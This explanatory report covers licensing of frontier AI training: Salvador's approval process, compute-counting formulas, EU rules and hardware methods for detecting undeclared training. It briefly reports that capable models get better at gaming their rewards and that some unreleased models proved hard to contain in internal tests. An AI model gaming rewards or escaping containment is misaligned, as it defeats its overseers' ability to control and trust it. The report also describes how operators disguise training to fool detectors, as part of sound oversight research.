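# What regulators can inspect inside a training run they license

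## What a training licence would ask a regulator to check

A training licence is government permission that a developer would need before training an AI model above a certain size. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Firms in these industries generally have to get approval before they start, report to the regulator while they operate, and follow safety rules. Proposals to license AI training concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

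Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom licensed the training of AI models as of early December 2026. In the United States, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a draft bill under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI work. In the United Kingdom, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed controls on training among the gaps in British regulation. No training licence is known to be in force anywhere else, though this is less certain for the European Union, China and South Korea, whose rules on AI are extensive and change often.

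### How developers train a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers text, often a sizeable part of the useful internet, and splits it into tokens (words or parts of words). The model has to predict each token from the ones before it. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a single step, in which the model receives a passage with the last word missing and has to supply it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and the process repeats for weeks or months.

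Developers track training progress with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. If the model gave probability p(i) to the token that actually came in position i, the loss over N tokens is −(1/N) · Σ ln p(i). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

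Thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres, do the arithmetic in a training run. The total amount of arithmetic is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By 2024 the most capable models cost more than a hundred million dollars to train, and few sites could train them.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on narrower material so that it behaves as, say, a helpful assistant. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. An inspector who checked only pretraining would miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous, even though Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, a proposal for licensing frontier models, attributed the vast majority of training compute to that stage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees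 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) named reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains in capability, and also as a source of risk, since more capable models get better at gaming their rewards.

During training, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Engineers can test a checkpoint while the run continues. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it.

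### An approval process for training

Salvador's proposal is the fullest design for a training licence so far. It is modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types, and would create a "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy. Licensing would apply from 10^26 operations of planned training compute, counting pretraining and fine-tuning together. Salvador took the figure from a 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and no model had reached it when the proposal appeared in August 2024. The threshold is deliberately flexible, so the regulator could also call in a run planned slightly below it or one with an unusual design.

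The process has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next. In the first phase, the two sides talk informally and the developer reports how much compute it plans to use. If the project is over the threshold, a board of inspectors and independent machine-learning experts then examines the developer's application for authorisation to train. Only this authorisation is a training licence in the strict sense.

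Once training starts, inspectors visit to check that the promised safeguards are running, and they compare test results at each checkpoint with the developer's forecasts. The board can order a pause if the model turns out far more capable than forecast. Because a run lasts months, the regulator uses that time to write the requirements the finished model must meet, while the developer plans an experiment for each. Salvador wants these requirements to be as precise as aircraft rules, one of which requires emergency lighting to hold its level for at least ten minutes after a landing.

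After training, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator gets white-box access (the model's weights and internals, and the ability to query it) and repeats a sample of the experiments. If satisfied, it issues a certificate listing the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Periodic retesting, incident reports and inspections continue while the model is in service, with fines or loss of the certificate as penalties.

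The application to train has five parts, and the regulator would have to decide whether to grant the licence based on the application alone. The table restates each part as a claim and gives one example of how the claim could be false and one of what it could leave out.

| Part of the application | What the developer claims | How it could be false | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | The model has this architecture, learns from this data and will go to these users | The run uses different data | Data that enters during post-training |
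| Training timeline | The run will use this many operations, in these stages | The run uses more operations than stated | A second run, or extra post-training, on other machines |
| Checkpoint capability estimates | At each checkpoint the model will score within this range | The scores understate what the model can do | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Safety measures | These tests and safeguards will operate from the first day | The developer skips tests or turns safeguards off | Risks for which the plan has no test |
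| Site certification and security | Training and storage will happen only at these sites, protected to this level | Protection is weaker than stated | Copies of the weights held elsewhere |

All five claims are about the future, so on the day of the application an inspector can confirm only a few things, such as whether the site has the required locks and network controls and whether the forecasts follow from the evidence behind them. Inspectors can check the other claims as the run proceeds. Salvador relies on incentives to keep the capability forecasts honest. A developer that overestimates capabilities has to pay for safeguards it does not need, and one that underestimates them risks a pause in the middle of an expensive run.

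### Whether the record is true, and whether it is complete

The last two columns of the table cover whether a record is true, meaning that everything in it happened as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing was left out. Checking each requires different evidence. Financial auditors also check separately whether the transactions in the books took place and whether any are missing.

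Sampling is a good way to check whether the entries in a training record are true. If one entry in twenty is false, an inspector who picks 60 at random, and can recognise a false one on examining it, has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. Sampling cannot show whether the record is complete, because a run that the developer never entered will not appear in any sample. To find such a run, the inspector needs a total from outside the record, such as the number of chips the developer controls, and must check whether the declared work accounts for all of them.

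The value of either kind of evidence depends on who supplied it and why it might be wrong. A careless developer mislabels a data set or loses the log of a restarted job. Its mistakes are unrelated to where the inspector will look, so a careful reading of its logs will expose many of them. Some developers will cut corners knowingly but with little planning. Salvador's example is a firm that finds frequent testing costly and tests only at the major checkpoints. Routine inspection has a fair chance of catching that too.

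A deceptive developer chooses what to falsify, and it knows what inspectors usually ask for. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted about 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal operation. The company answered regulators' questions with false or incomplete technical explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. To catch a firm like that, an inspector needs to be somewhat unpredictable and to have evidence that the firm either did not produce or could not practically have forged. Salvador therefore suggests that regulators keep secret which experiments they will repeat, and wants legal protection for whistleblowers.

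Salvador also grades the ways a developer might break the rules by how hard they would be to deal with. Training above the threshold without telling the regulator is a "shallow" problem, because such runs are very expensive and few sites can host them. Fraudulent test results and neglected safeguards are "blurry", meaning that the evidence does not yet settle how hard they would be to deal with. Secret use of an uncertified model, including use inside the company, is "deep". The "shallow" grade now looks too optimistic, because it rested partly on the executive order, no longer in force, that required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity.

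### Why license training and not only release

Most licensing schemes control the sale of a product. A drug company needs approval to market a compound, but not to synthesise it in its laboratory. A government could in principle treat AI the same way and license only a model's release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the main reasons to license training too. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers use models internally and give them to paid testers long before the public sees them, and some models may never be meant for public use. Overseeing development would also let the regulator see what is coming early enough to adapt the rules.

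Control at this stage has precedents, though fewer. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register with the federal government and submit to inspection.

The argument about internal use was largely a forecast in 2023, but by late 2026 it described the industry. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November, after conversations with more than two dozen people, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that some of these have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind some of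 the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

A licence that applied only on release would not cover a model its developer chose not to release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The accounts of what happened in internal tests come from unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot judge how severe the failures were, but the case for licensing training does not depend on those accounts.

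### The dispute over licensing

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for only the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also discussed a supervisory authority that penalises breaches after the fact, and described licensing as the more preventative approach. They listed what could go wrong: rules that become fixed too early, burdens that slow safety research as well as other work, regulators who know less than the firms they regulate, and a stronger position for the leading companies.

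Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists and long-standing critics of AI hype, think those dangers are decisive. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they first argued that licensing would be hard to enforce. Malicious actors can ignore the rule, so the government would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, took 60 days to train on 384 chips, which they estimated cost under a million dollars. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

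The Falcon example is a weaker argument against a threshold like Salvador's than it seems. Running without pause at their rated peak of about 312 trillion operations a second each, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, roughly 1/160 of the 10^26 that would require a licence. The trend towards smaller models with greater capability is a better argument, and Salvador accepts it. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold will therefore leave increasingly capable models unlicensed, which Salvador counts among the deep problems. People still disagree about whether a few years of control over the most capable models are worth having. Those years may be very valuable to anyone who expects the gravest risks to appear first in those models and defences to improve in the meantime.

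Narayanan and Kapoor also object that licensing would concentrate power. If only a handful of companies may build the best models, thousands of applications will share the same security flaws, and those companies will gain outsized influence over acceptable speech and public opinion. They saw the lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture. The suspicion had some basis. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing agency, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The two objections are in tension, since a rule that anyone can evade would do little to concentrate the market. They are compatible in one case, where law-abiding small developers give up and reckless ones carry on.

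The critics have since changed their view of the technology more than their view of control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they focus on making society more resilient instead of restricting who has the models.

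Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found in *An FDA for AI?* that approval like the US Food and Drug Administration's would suit frontier AI badly if applied in a simple way, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. The difficulty of defining the product directly affects a training licence, because a developer can resume training from any checkpoint and get a different model, whereas a pill has a fixed composition.

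Verification would still be a problem without licences. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned against a single AI super-regulator and preferred incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, so that the state could verify companies' claims without a large staff. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives takes a similar approach and would license the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor checking how much compute a run used, or which data went into it, needs the same evidence as a licensing inspector and can be deceived in the same ways.

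## Measuring how much compute a run used

Salvador's proposal requires a developer to get a licence once its planned training compute reaches 10^26 operations, so the regulator first has to establish how much compute a run involves. No single meter shows the total, so engineers calculate it in one of two ways, which start from different figures.

### Two formulas

One calculation starts from the model:

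training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND, which estimates training compute, N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process one token. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeat passes over the same text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the European Commission, explains the six. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

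A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. Training a sparse model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion per token takes about as much compute per token as training a dense model with 400 billion. An inspector who put the total parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute fivefold.

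The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The omission would matter more for a model trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or longer.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

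Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the data sheet for one chip. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers, so an inspector has to know which format the run used. Time is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the result of an earlier step.

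Suppose a developer declares a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. The model-based formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and reports 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster therefore performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and needs 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days, to complete the run. The two results agree, and the run needs no licence.

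If the same chips had run for the same 56 days at 45 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and the run would have needed a licence. The threshold falls at about 41.7 per cent utilisation. An inspector can count the chips and confirm the dates, but where the developer owns the cluster, the utilisation figure comes from the developer's own logs. Without those logs, the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent puts the total anywhere between 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The model-based figure has the same weakness, since another 1.7 trillion tokens would also have put the run over the threshold, and the token count comes from the developer's records too.

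Comparing the two results is still worthwhile, and Erben and colleagues want developers to report both, but the check is coarse. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and earlier work found differences of up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that the comparison cannot expose fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas and can make the results agree.

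### Records that can cross-check the figures

Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, can confirm some of the inputs. They record which chips each job held and for how long, which makes them the most direct evidence for the number of chips and the running time, but they are bulky. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Although averages are easy to file, they are hard to test by sampling, so a regulator that accepted them would still want the developer to keep the raw logs.

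Chip purchases set an upper limit on the compute a run could have used. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete the example run about seven times in 56 days. The purchase shows that Meta could train above the threshold, but not what share of the chips went into one model rather than serving users or running experiments.

Electricity use is a closer measure of how hard the chips worked. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate chip-hours from this figure. Power does not rise in proportion to useful arithmetic, though, so the conversion needs calibrating for each type of chip.

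None of these sources contains the number of parameters or tokens. An inspector has to get those from the model's design documents and the data pipeline, which developers guard more closely than their hardware records. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation.

### What cloud providers can see

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider holds a second set of records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to examine what those records contain.

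| Information | Do providers have it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

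A provider can work out a customer's compute budget, the most computation the customer could have done with the chips in the time available, from billing data alone. Few customers have a budget large enough to train a frontier model, so the figure is a good way to decide whom to look at. But it depends on an assumed utilisation, which can mislead. Heim and colleagues say a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but at the chip's rated 16-bit speed, those inputs give nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

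A provider that reads the counters on the chips can measure compute more accurately, and could supply an independent figure in a case like the 45 per cent example. That figure would still be an upper limit on the size of the run, because the counters also record work that contributed nothing to the model.

Providers would therefore need to distinguish training from other work. Large pretraining runs are recognisable because they keep tens of thousands of chips in steady use, with regular traffic among the chips and little traffic with the outside world. In one set of experiments, software correctly sorted AI jobs by model type 95 per cent of the time. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would hold on commercial clusters, because the experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high when each false alarm goes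 to a regulator.

These records are also not always independent. Some of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so one firm produces both sets of records. When a customer uses several providers, each has a record of only part of the total compute, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that lets a regulator add up the parts. A European regulator would face a further difficulty because around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues.

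Without reading the customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently check whether a model was trained on a particular data set or given a particular test. Signed reports from the chips might eventually make this possible, but nobody had proved the technique in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

### What counts as one run

Both formulas assume that a run has a beginning and an end. Developers now update models for months after release, train small models on the output of large ones, and let models generate much of their own training data. A regulator needs a rule for which of this compute to add together.

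Among the public laws covered in the sources, European law has the most detailed rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This is not a licence, because the developer does not have to wait for permission, but the counting problem is the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

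The guidelines treat a model as beginning with its large pretraining run, and they count everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. If this rule applied to a 10^26 threshold, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to pretrain would reach the threshold once later updates added another 10^25, possibly long after the public started using it. The Commission therefore tells developers whose first estimate is below its threshold to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. A developer also cannot reset the count by starting a "new" model from old weights, because the compute that produced those weights counts too.

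Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. The last column of this table adds what an inspector would have to find out to apply each rule.

| Compute spent on | Does it count? | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes | That the list of training stages is complete |
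| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | How much the developer generated, not only how much it kept |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | Where the weights came from |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | That the data really is public |
| Training a larger model from which this one is distilled | No | That the developer used the larger model only as a teacher |
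| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | Which jobs trained the reward model |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | No | That the results did not become training data |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | That nothing from them entered the final model |

A run's measured compute can depend heavily on whether the rule counts the generation of synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the generation of all 100. Suppose the samples are of equal length and the model that generates them is as large as the one being trained. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. Applying 6 × N × D to only the ten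 chosen samples would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

Experts disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when other developers could reuse the data, because such data resembles any other data set and an auditor can rarely tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission followed the recital.

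In reinforcement learning, too, generating the model's attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is the extreme case. Choosing one move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, since its results were useful only to the model that was learning at that moment. The guidelines do not discuss AlphaGo Zero, but their general rule would also include the search.

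In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, called its parent or teacher. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from its parent while staying under the threshold. This gap matters less for a training licence than for a rule about products, because a large enough parent would need its own licence even if the developer never released it.

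The exceptions make verification harder. Hardware records cover everything that ran on the chips but do not separate the training of a reward model from the training of the main model if both used the same machines. Each exception lets the developer subtract something from the hardware total, and the evidence for this is usually the developer's own label for a job. Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques for this reason. An inspector under the Commission's rules would do better to start with the hardware total and ask the developer to justify each deduction.

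### The margin of error

The European Commission lets developers use either formula, or another method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. They must write down their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits in any notification. All operations count equally, whether the chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

A margin of 30 per cent is reasonable for an estimate that developers have to make before training begins, but it is much wider than the gap that decided the worked example. Under such a rule, a developer that reported 9.6 × 10^25 operations could have used as many as 1.25 × 10^26, and its report would still have been acceptable. With a threshold of 10^26, the true figure could be on either side for any report between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

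A regulator cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can decide who bears it. It could require a licence, or at least a closer review, for every run whose upper estimate passes the threshold, which in practice means every run reported above 7.7 × 10^25. Salvador's provision for calling in runs slightly below the threshold would have much the same effect. Developers just under the threshold would face more paperwork, but the result would depend much less on the exact utilisation figure.

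### Whether compute still tracks capability

Even an accurate count of training compute is of little use if compute no longer indicates what a model can do. The case for thresholds rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as developers use more compute for pretraining. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, wrote that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question, which a count of training compute does not include.

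Post-training that uses little compute is the harder case. Erben and colleagues estimated that one stage of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but the stage increased total compute by only about 1/80,000, far too little to be caught by any compute threshold. Mills's account of the rapid gains of 2026 suggests that post-training has become more important since.

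The European threshold has come under pressure for covering too many models. France and Germany pushed to raise it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

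No single threshold can fix both problems. A higher one would spare older and less capable models, but it would also miss more of the small models made capable by better methods. A regulator therefore has to choose what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues would use it only to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they recommended raising the European figure to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The evidence of weakening matters less for that purpose, because developers have so far tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger runs. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute, which counts toward a threshold as long as the rules include the compute spent on the model's own attempts.

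Compute is also a useful measure for a licence that applies before training, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use once it has committed the chips. There is no model to test at that point, so the developer can only forecast measures such as loss or test scores.

This defence would fail if developers stopped training larger models and got most of their gains from improvements to existing models that used little compute. Erben and colleagues say that such a shift would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, though they saw no sign of it in 2025. The AI Act partly guards against this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. To use that power, the Commission needs evidence of what the model can do, which neither formula provides.

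## Detecting training that was not declared

Suppose the developer in the earlier example owns 100,000 chips and declares that its 56-day run used half of them. The other 50,000 could have trained a second model of the same size in the same 56 days, and even an accurate record of the declared run would not show it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a developer can report its training selectively unless regulators know which chips belong to the cluster.

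To detect undeclared training without relying on the developer's records, researchers have proposed sensors on the power supply, recorders on the network cables and chips that sign reports of their own activity. The test results in this section come from laboratories and simulations, not from working frontier data centres.

### What total energy use can rule out

Every operation costs energy, so a regulator's own meter on the power feed should limit how much computing a site could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit is. They assumed a perfect meter and a regulator that had confirmed the declared work really ran. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

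β = the smaller of h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × s

The first expression is the limit set by energy. The declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, and each declared operation uses between r_min and r_max of energy. The meter cannot show where in that range the work fell, so the difference could have powered hidden operations, each using r_hidden. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The second expression is the limit set by machine time, where s is how fast hidden work could run compared with declared work.

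On Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, a declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the least energy a hidden operation took was 0.51 picojoules. With b at about 0.26 and s at 2, the worst case comes when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. β is then 1.16, which means the meter could not rule out hidden work larger than everything the machine could have done in the declared format.

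That bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. But in a test on a real A100, hidden work using 41 per cent of capacity left the total within the range that a run with no hidden work could have drawn. The true limit on hidden work for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity.

A regulator could lower β to 0.34 by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy used. If it could also assume that the hidden work resembled the language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, β would fall to 0.071, and a further restriction on idle power would lower it to 0.059. All these improvements depend on knowing the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, so total electricity use is only a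 weak check on hidden training.

### The rhythm of training in a site's power

Changes in a cluster's power draw over time are better evidence of training than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through each step together. They draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second for weeks. A cluster answering users' questions has no such regular cycle, because requests of different lengths keep arriving and finishing.

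Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this beat in October 2026. It cuts a five-minute power reading into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame. A single slow or overheated chip can change the pace of a whole run, so the detector looks for a frequency that stands out but may drift. It scores the best path through the frames:

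V = (1/n) × max [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

Here n is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j, and L is how far that band is above the typical level, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalizes jumps between bands. The method comes from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

The detector caught at least 96 per cent of readings with a main training run when the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of readings without one would trigger a false alarm. A conventional test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent when the pace was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. The meter must measure at least twice a second and average each measurement over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 per cent. The meter must also be close enough to the chips to pick up the beat before equipment for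 smoothing the load on the grid flattens it.

All these figures come from simulated power readings. The training half of the simulation follows a published model with parameters from measurements of real data centres. The researchers built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. A real site with more regular inference than the simulation assumes would produce more false alarms.

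They also tested eight ways an operator might try to hide training. The detector still caught at least 95 per cent of readings in 43 of the 46 settings, but the most effective strategy hid 73 per cent of them. A regulator would watch for longer than a single five-minute reading, however, and would have to combine readings anyway to limit false alarms. With 288 readings a day, a 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site.

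Kimpson and colleagues combine the scores by converting each into p, the probability of a score at least that high without a main training run. They multiply the values of 1/(2√p) and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. When there is no such run, each value averages about one, so the product rarely grows. The test flagged 87 per cent of the best-hidden runs within a day and raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. For 25 of the 200 hidden runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

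In trials with a very small model, the most effective strategy for hiding training needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. Another strategy needed 267 per cent more. At 93 per cent, the 56-day example run would take about 108 days. Nobody has measured how much extra compute hiding would need at frontier scale, and a developer with idle chips might be willing to use it.

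Training below the licensing threshold is legal, and a large developer does a great deal of it. The detector can find a repeating pattern but cannot measure the size of the run that produced it. Some routine inference and the chips' own power management can also produce such patterns. In practice, a regulator would use the meter to ask whether each pattern belongs to a job the developer has declared.

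### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor on the chip's own power cable picks up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. When tested on models absent from its training data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five seconds of current measurements. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because the chip's power draw briefly dips during them.

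The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise without including that disguise in its examples. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. Adding a rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

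Nvidia chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second on nine chip models. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate and labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, but only 43 to 87 per cent on single chips when the evader had studied the classifier. These results weaken Heim and colleagues' objection that such classification might not work beyond a few kinds of hardware. The counters suit a cloud provider watching a customer, but a developer that owns its chips also controls the software that reads the counters and could return invented values.

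Both classifiers learn from examples of training, but the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) needs no examples of hidden training. The developer declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different. Hidden work has to resemble the declared work closely to avoid being flagged.

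Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The test day contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. There were no false alarms in the remaining half hour of inference, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

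The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When these recordings left out idle time and the processing of prompts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. Other faults in the reference were not apparent. With one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training that took place during the recording could have the same effect.

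Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. They would also need to test the monitor with work they know to be training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all the training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. The test would need to include training mixed with other work, because a faulty monitor can miss this even when it detects plain training.

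An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor suits a cluster that serves a few fixed models. Researchers who try new experiments every day would either set it off constantly or need a new recording for each experiment.

| Signal | Evidence | Ordinary training | Attempted concealment | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat in site power | Simulation | At least 96% of readings caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day | 1% of readings, or about 0.1% of runs over a day |
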